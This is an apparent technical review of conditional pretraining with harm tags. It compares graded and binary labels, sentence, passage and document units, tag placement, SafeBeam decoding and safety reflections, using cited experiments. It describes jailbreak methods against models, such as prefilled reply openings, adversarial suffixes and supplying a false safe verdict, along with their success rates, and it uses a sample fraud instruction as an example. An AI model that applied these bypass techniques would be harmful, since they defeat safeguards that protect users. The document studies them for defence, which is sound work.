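If each level is a special token, the six tags start out as unrelated vocabulary items, and the loss does not depend on their order. Suppose the correct tag is level 5 and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, whether the remaining 0.8 went to the adjacent level 4 or to level 0, at the other end of the scale.

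The model can still learn some of the order from the text. Passages at levels 4 and 5 probably share more words and subjects than passages at levels 0 and 5, so the model will tend to confuse adjacent levels. The classifier's errors blur the boundary between two levels, but they also give the model evidence that the levels are close, because they put the same kind of passage under adjacent tags.

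A developer can also build the order of the levels into the tags. One way is to use numerals, since the model learns from ordinary text that 4 comes between 3 and 5. Another is to make the tags cumulative, so that a level 3 passage gets markers for "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3". The model then learns the "at least 3" marker from level 5 passages too, which eases the shortage of data at the highest levels, although the worst passages need five markers each.

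The order of the scores may matter less for recognising harm than for generating text. Maini and colleagues' embedding classifiers worked better when trained to treat the six scores as separate classes than when trained to predict a number that was then rounded. A user who asks a language model for level 1 text depends more on the order. If the model has learned the scores as six unrelated tags, only the text it saw under each tag would make its level 1 output milder than its level 2 output.

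A scheme can use numbers and still have only two labels. Prabhumoye and colleagues put "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5" in front of text and used no other values, so a sample that scored 0.8 also got "toxicity: 0.5". A user could type "toxicity: 0.3", but the model would have no training examples of that label and would have to generalize from what it had learned about numbers elsewhere. The good results of this method are therefore evidence for two labels. Their other method, which used written instructions, was also binary, so comparing the two provides no evidence about graded scores.

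### Several kinds of harm on one scale

A severity scale ranks harms as if they differed mainly in degree. The rubric of Maini and colleagues gives a score of 2 to minor insults, medical advice that lacks a disclaimer, and brief mentions of politics. These have little in common except that a cautious school might object to them. A model trained with a tag for score 2 has to learn to predict all three from it, and a user who asks for score 0 to avoid insults also steers the model away from medicine and politics.

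The top of the scale is just as mixed, since a level 5 tag may mark a death threat, a list of home addresses or the fraudster's line. A company could not set a threshold on this scale that blocks fraud but permits the violent threats in a thriller.

The short reasons that accompany the scores, such as "hate speech" or "financial advice", contain some of the missing information, and a developer could group them into categories. The developer would need to check the reasons first, because small models sometimes give absurd ones.

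Phrase lists are an easier source of categories but a poor one. Maini and colleagues describe what a corpus contains by counting phrases from 14 categories of harm. The self-harm list includes "suicide hotline", and the privacy list includes "medical record". Such lists are reasonable for measuring how often a subject comes up, but using them for tagging would put a self-harm tag on a page that offers help.

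The best evidence on category tags comes from fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues put a token at the start of each training response to mark it as an answer or a refusal. One model had a single refusal token, and another had five, one for each reason to refuse. Only one of the five reasons was safety. The others were that a question was incomplete, had no definite answer, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated the model as a person. The test had 1,000 questions that the models should refuse and 379 similar ones that they should answer.

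Under ordinary sampling, the model with one refusal token and the model with five performed about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.940 and 0.935. The five-token model did better when the researchers adjusted the thresholds for individual categories. They made it refuse whenever the token for either of its two weakest categories was the most likely refusal token and had a probability above 0.1. Correct refusals rose from 85% to 90% in one category and from 86% to 94% in the other, while wrong refusals stayed at about 12%. Applying the same threshold to the single token raised wrong refusals from 13% to 23%.

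This comparison somewhat favours categories, because the researchers chose the two thresholds by trying values on the test questions and simply gave the single token the same value. At that setting, the single token also produced more correct refusals than the category tokens in four of the five categories. But the experiment shows that a developer can make the model more cautious about one category without making it more cautious about everything.

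Categories only work separately if they don't overlap. When Jain and colleagues switched off one category's token at a time, refusals in that category fell and the others hardly changed. The exception was questions that treated the model as a person. Many of these asked for things like stock tips, and the model refused them under another category, such as safety or lack of current information. Passages in pretraining data can overlap categories too, so some may need two tags. The fraudster's line, for example, belongs under both fraud and theft of personal data, and if it is tagged only FRAUD, a user who excludes privacy violations will not exclude it.

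A category also needs harmless examples on its own subject. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to refuse questions about events that happened after its training data ended or whose date was unclear. Refusals of ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0% to 15%. Adding an equal number of similar questions that the model could answer prevented this. A pretraining corpus usually has plenty of harmless writing about medicine or crime, which can serve as these examples if the classifier doesn't tag it as harmful too.

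One way to limit the cost of categories is to put the general verdict first. The safety reflections of Li and colleagues do this by following the word "unsafe" with a category. The probability then splits into two parts:

p(unsafe, fraud | x) = p(unsafe | x) · p(fraud | unsafe, x)

The model learns the first part from all 40 million harmful passages in the running example, and confusing fraud with privacy doesn't affect it. The experiments vary the spacing between reflections and which stages of training include them, so they don't show how much the category adds.

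A developer could go further and grade every category separately. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier fine-tuning method, SteerLM (2023), in which a classifier scores responses on seven attributes. Scoring harm this way would separate mildly harmful medical advice from dangerous medical advice without putting either on the same scale as insults. But 14 categories with five levels each make 70 labels. Each label would cover an average of about 570,000 of the 40 million harmful passages, and rare combinations of category and level would have far fewer.

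### Graded tokens in fine-tuning

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest demonstration of graded tags. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 in a loop. The model wrote continuations of prompts, and Perspective API scored their toxicity. The researchers sorted the continuations by score into five equal-sized groups (quantiles) and gave each group its own reward token. The model then trained on each text and its token, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2. In the next round, it wrote new continuations when prompted with the token for the least toxic group.

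On 10,000 harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. The tokens also worked as a scale, since toxicity fell steadily from the worst group's token to the best group's.

Lu and colleagues then tried three, five, seven and nine groups. More groups produced less toxic text and slightly worse language. Adding groups also narrowed what the best token stood for, from the cleanest third of the texts with three groups to the cleanest ninth with nine. The researchers attribute the gain partly to the higher average score in the best group. Two labels with an equally strict threshold might therefore have done as well, which would fit the very low threshold that Korbak and colleagues chose.

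The worse groups were still useful. When the researchers trained only on the best group, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4% on their validation prompts, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive. Graded tokens also give a developer some control over misuse. Lu and colleagues point out that a developer could erase the parameters of the most toxic tokens before releasing a model, so that users could not request that text directly.

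Equal groups suit text that a model generates during fine-tuning better than they suit a pretraining corpus. Five equal groups in the running example would hold 200 million passages each. Even with perfect scoring, the worst group would contain the 40 million harmful passages and 160 million harmless ones, so 80% of it would be harmless. The developer would need 25 groups for the worst one to hold only harmful text, and the other 24 tags would mark tiny differences between harmless passages. Levels based on fixed scores avoid this problem, but they produce groups of very unequal size.

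### An experiment that would decide it

A literature search found no pretraining experiment that compares binary and graded harm tags on the same corpus. For now, a general harmful tag followed by a category seems safer, because the developer can ignore the category if it proves unreliable. Saving every passage's score and reason makes it easy to write different tags for the next training run.

A direct test would pretrain six models on the same passages, with scores from the same classifier and tags in the same positions.

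| Model | Tags |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Safe for scores 0 to 2, harmful for 3 to 5 |
| C | Safe for score 0, harmful for 1 to 5 |
| D | Six levels |
| E | Six tags as common as those in D, but shuffled at random within scores 0 to 2 and within scores 3 to 5 |
| F | Safe for scores 0 to 2, a category of harm for 3 to 5 |

Models D and E have the same number of tags, and each tag is equally common in both. If D does better than E, the gain must come from the information about severity. If E does worse than B, dividing the text among more tags itself hurts performance. Comparing C and D avoids the ambiguity in the *Quark* results, because the safe tag in C and the level 0 tag in D cover exactly the same passages. Any difference between the texts the two models produce with these tags would come from how the other passages are tagged.

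People would have to rate the severity and kind of harm in the output, because if the classifier that assigned the tags did this, it would repeat its own mistakes. They should also rate answers to harmless questions about medicine and politics, where model F could improve the most. The researchers would repeat each run with different random seeds and measure attack success rates again after benign fine-tuning. If D produced no cleaner text than C under the safest tag, and was no better than B at distinguishing threats from insults, there would be little reason to use levels.

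## Tagging sentences, passages or whole documents

The developer has to choose how much text each tag covers. In a long unit, one harmful sentence can go untagged because the rest is harmless, or it can cause the whole unit to be tagged as harmful. A short unit can separate a sentence from the context that makes it harmful or harmless.

### The first tags on single sentences

Early work on conditional training put one tag in front of each document. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues instead put their good and bad tokens before individual sentences or lines of code. They split the text into sentences because Detoxify was trained mainly on short comments.

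The models had 124 million parameters and trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. These came from 1.95 million documents for the tasks of avoiding toxicity and personal data, and from 1.5 million Python files for the style guide task. To generate text, the researchers gave the model a good token, then set the probabilities of both the good and bad tokens to zero. For code, they blocked only the bad token, so the model could write a new good token before each line.

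They compared tagging with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores. The last column gives each toxicity model's average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after fine-tuning on each test. A network with random starting weights averaged 53.4.

| Method | What happens to a bad sentence | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Nothing | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | A bad token precedes it | 71.4 |
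| Filtering | It goes if its document has a poor average score | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | The loss penalises the model for making it probable | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if it scores below the model's own estimate | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less in the loss | 58.2 |

Conditional training reduced average toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011, measured on 4,096 samples per model, the largest fall of any method. The conditional model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, though its samples used a less varied vocabulary. Filtering, the strongest alternative, reduced style violations in code more than the tags did, but on code and personal data it moved the model's predictions further from GPT-3's than any other method, which suggests a loss of ability. On a programming test with 100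 attempts per problem, however, only filtering matched ordinary pretraining, and conditional training did no better than filtering or the two regression methods.

The researchers also had another language model attack each model over ten rounds. It wrote prompts likely to draw out toxic text, personal data or badly styled code, then used the results of each round to write more. On toxicity and personal data, the conditional model's average score after the last round was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. But the scores kept rising from round to round with no sign of levelling off.

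The conditional model's protection was uneven against the most effective prompts. The worst prompt for toxicity produced an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditional one. But the conditional model did worse on personal data. A list of placeholder email addresses led it to produce 0.058 detected items per character, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model's worst prompt.

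The sentence-level design may be partly responsible. During the attacks, the good token came before the prompt, and the reply had no token of its own. In training, each good token had covered a single sentence in which the detector had found no email address. The model therefore had no examples of a good token followed by a list of addresses, and the token's sentence had ended before the reply began. A developer who tags sentences could repeat the safe tag before each new sentence of the output, as Korbak and colleagues allowed for code.

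### No published test of document tags

Korbak and colleagues write that tags worked "substantially better" on sentences and lines than on whole documents, but they publish no figures for this and describe no experiment with document tags. Korbak (2024) repeats the claim without figures in *Aligning language models with human preferences*. In a footnote, he describes an "unfortunate mismatch" in the experiments, which filtered whole documents but tagged smaller units for conditional training. Filtering out single sentences would have required changes so that the model could still generate complete documents. Some of the tags' advantage over filtering may therefore come from the smaller unit.

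Prabhumoye and colleagues state in their introduction that their methods reduce toxicity by 11% more on samples of 2,000 tokens than on documents. That figure comes from an experiment comparing two filters, and neither model in it had labels, so it doesn't show whether labels work better on samples or on documents.

For one model of 357 million parameters, a filter removed every document scoring above 0.5, which was 2.5% of documents. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell by 4.6% relative to a matching baseline. For another, a filter removed every sample scoring above 0.5, which was 4.1% of samples, and the chance fell by 16%. But the sample filter removed a larger share of the text, and clean samples replaced the ones it removed, while the removed documents were not replaced. The result is therefore only weak evidence that filters work better on smaller units, and it provides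 no evidence about labels.

Their practical reason for using samples is more convincing. The models read 2,048 tokens at a time, so a 6,000-token document is split into three training samples, and a tag at the top appears only in the first. A developer who tags whole documents has to repeat the tag at the start of every sample. Longer context windows make such splits rarer, but many are still too short to hold a book.

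A document's score depends on the unit being scored, so the choice of unit affects which documents get tagged. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored ten documents whole, as an average over 2,000-character pieces, and as an average over 5,000-character pieces. At a threshold of 0.2, the first method would tag three documents, the second four and the third five. One document ranked fifth cleanest when scored whole and eighth when scored in the larger pieces. A developer who changes the unit therefore has to recalibrate the threshold.

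### One harmful sentence among twenty

Suppose a document has twenty sentences. One scores 0.9 and the others score 0.01 each. The mean is

(0.9 + 19 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.055

With a threshold of 0.5, the document isn't tagged as harmful, and the model learns the harmful sentence as safe text. The mean would reach 0.5 only if twelve of the twenty sentences scored 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 tags the document as harmful, but it also tags one in which every sentence scores a harmless 0.06.

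Korbak and colleagues averaged sentence scores for their filter, with a toxicity limit of about 0.0008. A mean with such a low threshold behaves much like a maximum, because one sentence scoring 0.9 would remove a 1,000-sentence document even if all the others scored zero.

The maximum score in the example is 0.9, so the tag covers all twenty sentences, even though nineteen of them are harmless. Using the maximum also makes the harmful tag depend partly on length, because a longer document gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. If the scorer wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in 9.5% of harmless documents with 20 sentences and in 63% of those with 200. Requiring two flagged sentences lowers the 63% to 26%, but that rule misses the document in the example.

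How much this matters depends on how harmful text is spread through the corpus. Suppose every document in the running example has ten passages, for a total of 100 million documents. If the 40 million harmful passages fill whole documents, a perfect scorer tags 4 million documents, and every passage under a harmful tag is harmful. If the same passages are scattered at random, about 34 million documents contain at least one. Tagging all of those documents would put the harmful tag on 335 million passages, of which only 12% are harmful.

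A thread on an abusive forum may be hostile from beginning to end, and one tag describes it well. But a crime novel or a court report has a few violent pages among many ordinary ones, so tagging the whole document as violent mislabels most of it.

### Harm that depends on the surrounding text

Tagging each sentence separately solves the problem of the twenty sentences, but it can miss harm that is clear only from the surrounding text. Suppose the fraudster's manual had used two sentences: "Tell her you work for the bank. Then ask for the code on her phone." The second could come from a helpline script. A step in a recipe for a poison may likewise say only to heat the mixture and stir it for an hour. Sentence-level tagging can also wrongly mark quotations as harmful, as when a police leaflet prints the fraudster's words as a warning or a history book quotes a speech that called for a massacre.

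Li and colleagues print a sample of training text in which a cut reversed the meaning of a sentence. The text is an old account of a debate about war against Native Americans. One side claimed, in a very long sentence, that no Native American ever stole a horse, burned a house or took a scalp. The software cut the sentence after the part about the horse. The next piece began with the burning and the scalping, without the denial, and the classifier labelled it "Violent".

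The developer can avoid this by treating the text that the scorer reads and the text that the tag covers as two separate choices. For each sentence, the procedure could be:

1. Give the scorer the document's title and the 300 tokens before the sentence.
2. Mark where the sentence begins and ends.
3. Ask for a score for that sentence alone, as the document uses it.
4. Put the tag on that sentence and move on to the next.

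The second half of the fraudster's instruction should then score high and the quoted speech low. In an early case, Korbak and colleagues gave each line of code its own score, although whether a line breaks the style guide can depend on the lines above it.

The scorer's context should come mostly from before the sentence being tagged, because a language model reads from left to right. Suppose a book quotes a racist speech and refutes it two pages later. A scorer that is given the refutation marks the speech as safe. The language model has to predict that tag before it reaches the refutation, so it learns to assign a lower probability of harm to racist speeches in general. The same problem arises when the scorer uses context that lies outside the model's training sample.

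Scoring in context also changes what the safe tag means, because the tag now covers hateful quotations inside a history book or a news report. This is an improvement if the model learns that the surrounding text is part of what makes the quotations safe. But if it associates the tag only with the quoted words, a request for safe text could produce hateful speech without that context. A developer worried about this can leave quotations untagged.

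### Passages of 100 words and labels on single tokens

For their safety reflections, Li and colleagues use a unit between the sentence and the document. Their software joins whole sentences until adding another would take the segment past 100 words, and it splits a sentence only if that sentence alone exceeds the limit. To test the segment length, the researchers trained models of 360 million parameters on 25 billion tokens with limits of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 words. They used the same limit in post-training.

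The table gives attack success rates. In the first attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. In the other two, an algorithm searches for characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. DirectHarm4 and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests.

| Longest segment | Opening supplied | Added string, DirectHarm4 | Added string, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 21.2% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
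| 200 words | 27.0% | 29.8% | 22.0% |
| 300 words | 39.4% | 24.2% | 30.7% |
| 1,000 words | 33.0% | 6.4% | 23.8% |

Segments of 100 words did best in all three columns, but there is otherwise no steady trend, and the models with 1,000-word segments did better than those with 300-word segments in every column. The 6.4% makes the longest segments look better than they are, because that model failed to refuse 61% of the same requests and apparently answered many of them with irrelevant text.

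The experiment also combines two changes, because a shorter segment gives the classifier less text to judge and makes the model pause for a verdict more often. The more frequent verdicts alone could explain the result, since a model that checks itself every 100 words can stop a harmful reply early, while a reply may end before a 1,000-word segment does. To separate the effects, a developer could score 1,000-word segments and repeat the verdict every 100 words. Li and colleagues tested no segments shorter than 100 words, so their results do not show whether tagging sentences would work better still.

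The best evidence on finer labels comes from filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving related subjects such as biology. They trained one classifier to label documents and another to label individual tokens. They tested two forms of token filtering. Both avoided training the model to predict medical tokens, but one left those tokens in the text while the other replaced them with a placeholder.

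Experiments with 521-million-parameter models varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. When token and document filtering worsened the prediction of medical text equally, token filtering worsened the prediction of biology text less. The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

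One explanation is that models learn from short fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A document filter can remove such a phrase only by discarding the whole page. They also report that a token classifier, unlike a document classifier, could learn from poor labels.

These results support using fine-grained labels to remove a subject, but they only partly apply to harm. A word such as "aorta" belongs to medicine wherever it appears, but no single word in the fraudster's line is harmful, and the harm comes from the instruction as a whole. A token classifier can still use the surrounding words, but people would struggle to agree on which tokens in the line to label as harmful. Rathi and Radford also used their labels to exclude tokens from training, not to add tags to the text.

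However, their first form of filtering removes the obstacle described in Korbak's footnote, because the document stays whole and only part of it is left out of the loss. Researchers could compare tagging and filtering on the same sentences.

Until someone runs such a test, passages of about 100 words, scored with the preceding text as context, are a reasonable default for fraud, incitement and other harm that takes several sentences to develop. But a few words are enough to identify a slur or a home address, so sentence tags would leave more of the surrounding text unmarked with little risk of losing the meaning.

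### What each unit costs

The choice of unit hardly affects the amount of computation if the scorer reads each unit separately, because it reads the whole corpus once either way. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. Li and colleagues used a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters to label text for models with 1.7 billion, so labelling takes about 2 × 0.6 / (6 × 1.7), or 12%, of the computation used for pretraining. They report about 3,200 H200 GPU-hours for 100 billion tokens, but that pipeline also ran a much larger model to write hints for a variant of the method.

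Scoring short units with context takes a lot of compute because the scorer rereads the same text for every unit. The table shows the running example with the same two model sizes. Sentences are 25 tokens long, documents are 1,000 tokens long, and every unit, safe or harmful, gets a one-token tag. For sentences and passages, the scorer also reads up to 300 tokens of preceding text.

| Unit | Number of units | Added length | Tokens the scorer reads | Scoring cost as a share of pretraining |
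|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 100 million | 0.1% | 100 billion | 12% |
| Passage | 1 billion | 1% | up to 400 billion | up to 47% |
| Sentence | 4 billion | 4% | up to 1.3 trillion | up to 153% |
| Token | 100 billion | 100% | 100 billion | 12% |

Scoring sentences in context this way could take more compute than the pretraining itself. The proportion shrinks as the language model grows, since the scorer can stay the same size. For a model of 170 billion parameters trained on the same corpus, scoring would take about 1.5% of the pretraining compute, down from 153%.

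Longer tags add more text than the table shows. A safety reflection on a safe segment has at least three tokens: an opening marker, a verdict and a closing marker. Adding one every 100 words, or roughly 130 tokens, makes the corpus at least 2% larger. Prabhumoye and colleagues reserved 48 of every 2,048 positions for their labels, also about 2%, and left the same space empty in the baseline.

Inserting a tag for every token would double the length of the corpus, but scoring every token takes little compute, because a token classifier reads each document once and scores each token in context. The developer can store these scores and later combine them into scores for sentences or passages. Trying a different unit of tagging requires a new threshold and another training run, but no further scoring.

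## Tags before, inside or after the text

The position of a tag determines when a developer can use it. A tag before a passage can influence the text from the first word. A tag after the passage can't influence that text, but it is based on the whole passage. Tags inside the passage give an estimate of harm while the model is still writing.

| Position | The fraudster's line in training | What the developer does during generation |
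|---|---|---|
| Before | HARMFUL Tell her you work for the bank, then ask for the code on her phone. | Supplies the safe tag and blocks the harmful one |
| Inside | Tell her you HARMFUL work for the bank, then ask for the code on her phone. | Compares the tag's probability across possible continuations |
| After | Tell her you work for the bank, then ask for the code on her phone. UNSAFE | Lets the model write verdicts and stop after an unsafe one |

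Each position goes with its own way of generating text, and most published results measure the two together.

### Supplying a safe tag before the text

When tags come before the text, the developer supplies the safe tag and blocks the harmful one, as Korbak and colleagues did. If the harmful tag weren't blocked, the model could write it at the next boundary and continue with the kind of text that follows it in the training data. The method adds one token and works with ordinary sampling.

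However, a safe tag only lowers the odds of harm, and the rest of the context can raise them again. In the running example, the classifier with the low threshold misses 10% of the harmful passages and passes 95% of the harmless ones. If the developer puts a safe tag on every passage below that threshold, each safe tag divides the odds of harm by 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5.

Now suppose a user supplies an opening that is 1,000 times as common in harmful text as in harmless text. If the context contains m safe tags, each on a different passage of the same document, the odds that the text is harmful are

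(0.04 / 0.96) × 1,000 × (0.10 / 0.95)ᵐ

| Safe tags in the context | Chance that the text is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 5% |

A single tag at the top is too weak to counter such an opening, and the user can make the opening longer while the tag stays the same. The model's own output can have a similar effect. If the model writes one hostile sentence under a safe tag, that sentence becomes part of the context and makes another more likely.

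Repeating the tag before every new passage helps, but probably less than the table shows. The calculation assumes that the classifier's misses are unrelated, but a classifier that misses one veiled threat will probably miss the next one by the same writer. Repetition also helps less at the high threshold, where the classifier misses 40% of the harmful passages and each safe tag therefore divides the odds by only 2.5.

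### Random tags inside the passage

Maini and colleagues insert a special token with 5% probability before each word in an unsafe segment except the first. They chose this rate after also trying 3% and 10%.

A 100-word passage gets about five tags this way, and only 0.6% of such passages get none. Short passages are more likely to get none. The fraudster's line has 15 words, so on its own it would get no tag 49% of the time, and the model would then train on it as if it were safe. Tags make up less than 5% of the tokens because tokenizers split some words. At 1.3 tokens per word, their share is 0.05 / 1.35, or 3.7%.

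Post-training on untagged text could weaken what the model has learned about the tags, so Maini and colleagues also added a small amount of tagged text to the post-training data.

### What the tag's probability means

Even a perfectly trained model would never give a randomly placed tag a high probability. For the tag to come next, the passage has to be a tagged one and the random draw has to select this particular word:

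p(tag next | context) = p(tagged passage | context) × 0.05

The tag probability is close to zero in a soup recipe and 0.05 in an obvious death threat, where the model can be sure that the passage is tagged. A developer who stopped replies at a tag probability of 0.5 would therefore never stop any, while a cut-off of 0.025 would stop those that are more likely than not to come from a tagged passage. The factor of 0.05 is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

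The formula gives the chance that a passage is tagged, which differs from the chance that it is harmful. At the low threshold in the running example, only 43% of tagged passages are harmful.

The context also includes any earlier tags, so the first tag in a passage shows that the passage is a tagged one. The ideal probability of another tag is then 0.05 before every later word, whatever the words are. A 100-word passage has 99 places for a tag, and on average only about 20 of them come before or at the first tag. The model has to use the words themselves to predict a tag only at those places.

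A long stretch without a tag is evidence in the other direction:

odds of a tagged passage = odds from the words alone × 0.95ⁿ

Here n is the number of words so far where a tag could have appeared but did not. The table is for a passage that would be 90% likely to be tagged, judging by its words alone.

| Words without a tag | Chance of a tagged passage | Ideal tag probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.045 |
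| 20 | 76% | 0.038 |
| 50 | 41% | 0.020 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.003 |

A model's reply normally contains no tags. If the model has learned these statistics well, the tag's probability will therefore fall as a harmful reply goes on, until the model detects the start of a new passage. A fixed cut-off on this probability would miss harm late in a long reply. Ranking candidates by it works better, because those of similar length have about the same factor of 0.95ⁿ.

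Low cut-offs can work in practice. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, fine-tuned three chat models to predict a special token during harmful replies. They flagged a reply when the token's probability passed 0.01 for one model and 0.001 for the other two. The ceiling of 0.05 doesn't explain these low cut-offs, because the paper's loss rewards the model for predicting the token at every position up to a randomly chosen one. A developer has to find a cut-off by testing the model on harmful and harmless replies.

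### SafeBeam step by step

SafeBeam uses only the ranking. It is a form of beam search, a method that extends several partial texts, called beams, side by side and keeps the most probable ones. Sam and colleagues ran it with 10 beams for 256 tokens. With k beams, each step works as follows:

1. For each beam, take the N most probable next tokens. This gives k × N candidates.
2. Multiply the probability of each beam by the probability of its new token.
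3. Run the model on each candidate and read the probability that the next token is the harmfulness tag.
4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
5. From the rest, keep the k candidates with the most probable text.

When the reply is complete, SafeBeam returns the most probable beam. The table uses invented numbers to show one step with two beams and three next words for each.

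| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability of the tag next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say you work for her bank | 0.28 | 0.040 | Dropped in step 4 |
| Say you work for her insurer | 0.04 | 0.036 | Dropped in step 4 |
| Say you work for her employer | 0.06 | 0.030 | Dropped in step 4 |
| Hang up and call your branch | 0.02 | 0.003 | Kept |
| Hang up and call your bank | 0.16 | 0.002 | Kept |
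| Hang up and call your family | 0.01 | 0.001 | Dropped in step 5 |

Ordinary beam search would have kept the two candidates that end in "bank", including the fraudulent one. SafeBeam drops the most probable text and continues with the advice to hang up. This works because one of the beams was harmless. If all six candidates had continued the fraud, SafeBeam would still have kept two of them.

The published algorithm lets the model choose the tag itself as the next token. The training data never contains two tags in a row, so a candidate that ends in a tag has almost no chance of being followed by another, and it passes the filter. One word later, the probability of a tag rises to about 0.05, and the filter will probably remove the candidate. Some tags may still get through. Sam and colleagues stopped the reply when the model produced the tag in their tests on harmless requests, and they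 suggest that a provider could show a standard refusal instead.

Step 3 takes a lot of compute. For each new token, ordinary sampling runs the model once, beam search runs it k times, and SafeBeam runs it k × N times. With 10 beams (k) and 10 next tokens for each (N), SafeBeam needs 100 runs, though they can happen in parallel.

### Half the candidates go even when all are harmless

SafeBeam discards half the candidates at every step, whether or not any of them is harmful. In a soup recipe, the tag might have a probability of 0.0004 after "knife" and 0.0001 after "spoon". Both are negligible, but the filter could still discard "knife". The effect is probably larger in medicine or crime reporting, where the classifier's false positives raise the tag's probability. A developer could reduce it by discarding only candidates whose tag probability exceeds a threshold, but neither Maini and colleagues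 nor Sam and colleagues report testing this.

Sam and colleagues tested SafeBeam on harmless instructions. The model refused these slightly more often the earlier in pretraining they introduced the tags and the other safety data, but the answers it gave were more helpful. They attribute the more helpful answers to the model learning the tag's meaning better when training on it starts earlier, so that the filter leaves better beams.

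### How much the tag contributes

After benign fine-tuning, the full recipe of Maini and colleagues, with tags and SafeBeam, had an attack success rate of about 8%. The previous version, with rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, had a rate of 20.0% according to the paper's text but 23.0% according to a chart, so the size of the last reduction is uncertain.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
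|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The 23.0% figure appears in both charts, once for the model with all the data measures and once for safety pretraining without SafeBeam. If that model was trained with tags, the tags made no visible difference under ordinary decoding, and the whole drop to 8.3% came from SafeBeam. If it was trained without them, the paper gives no result for a tagged model under ordinary decoding. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that tags by themselves lower the attack success rate.

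The drop depends on tagging, because SafeBeam can't work without a trained tag, but part of it may come from beam search itself. Sam and colleagues, who followed the same SafeBeam settings, compared SafeBeam with random sampling from the ten most probable tokens. After refusal training, a model's most probable reply to a harmful request may be a refusal, with harmful answers appearing only in some random samples. If so, an ordinary beam search would lower the rate of harmful answers without using any tag.

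Two more runs would separate these effects. One would use ordinary beam search on the tagged model, and the other would use beam search on an untagged model, with a separate classifier choosing which half of the candidates to drop. If the classifier did as well as the tag, a developer could get the same protection without tagging the pretraining data.

There is some evidence that tags change the model itself. Sam and colleagues found that linear probes separated safe from harmful text better in models trained with tags than in models trained on the other safety data alone. Special decoding can't explain the difference because the comparison didn't use any, but better separation doesn't necessarily lead to safer replies.

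### A verdict after every passage

Li and colleagues published Safety Reflection Pretraining in June 2026 and have revised it since. They prepare the pretraining data in five steps:

1. Split each document into segments of up to 100 words.
2. Label each segment with the safety classifier Qwen3Guard.
3. Write the verdict after the segment, between an opening and a closing marker, and add a category such as "Violent" if the segment is unsafe.
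4. After an unsafe verdict, add the token that normally marks the end of a text.
5. Join the segments again in their original order.

The end-of-text token teaches the model to stop after writing something unsafe. The rest of the document follows the token in the training data, so the model learns from that text too.

In post-training, Li and colleagues add verdicts to the example replies in the same way, and they also begin each reply with a verdict on the user's request. The loss covers the reply and all its verdicts but not the request.

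The verdict's position is fixed, so its probability is not multiplied by 0.05. At that position, the ideal probability of "Unsafe" is the chance that the classifier would call the segment unsafe, so a cut-off of 0.5 flags segments that the classifier would more likely than not call unsafe. The method also works with ordinary sampling, because the model generates both the verdict and the stop token.

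A verdict that comes after the text can't prevent the first harmful segment. If users see the reply as the model writes it, they may read up to 100 words before it stops, though often fewer. In two examples from Li and colleagues, an attacker had supplied the start of a harmful reply, and the model finished the sentence, marked it unsafe and stopped. A provider can keep users from seeing harmful segments by holding back each segment until its verdict arrives.

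Each verdict also comes before the next segment, so it can act like a tag placed in front of that segment. An attacker can try to exploit this by supplying a false verdict. In the experiment with invented drugs, starting the model's reply with a safe verdict produced a harmful answer 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the reply started with the word "The".

### Results for safety reflections

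Li and colleagues pretrained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, one with safety reflections and one without. Both then went through post-training that included safety examples. The researchers also tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, which has the same size and architecture.

All three models refused nearly all direct harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for the stronger attacks used to compare segment lengths.

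| Model | Opening supplied | Added string, DirectHarm4 | Added string, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| SafeLM | 60.9% | 24.9% | 23.6% |
| Safety reflections | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Safety reflections with hints | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The hints in the last row are notes of about 15 words in which a 20-billion-parameter model described what the next segment would contain.

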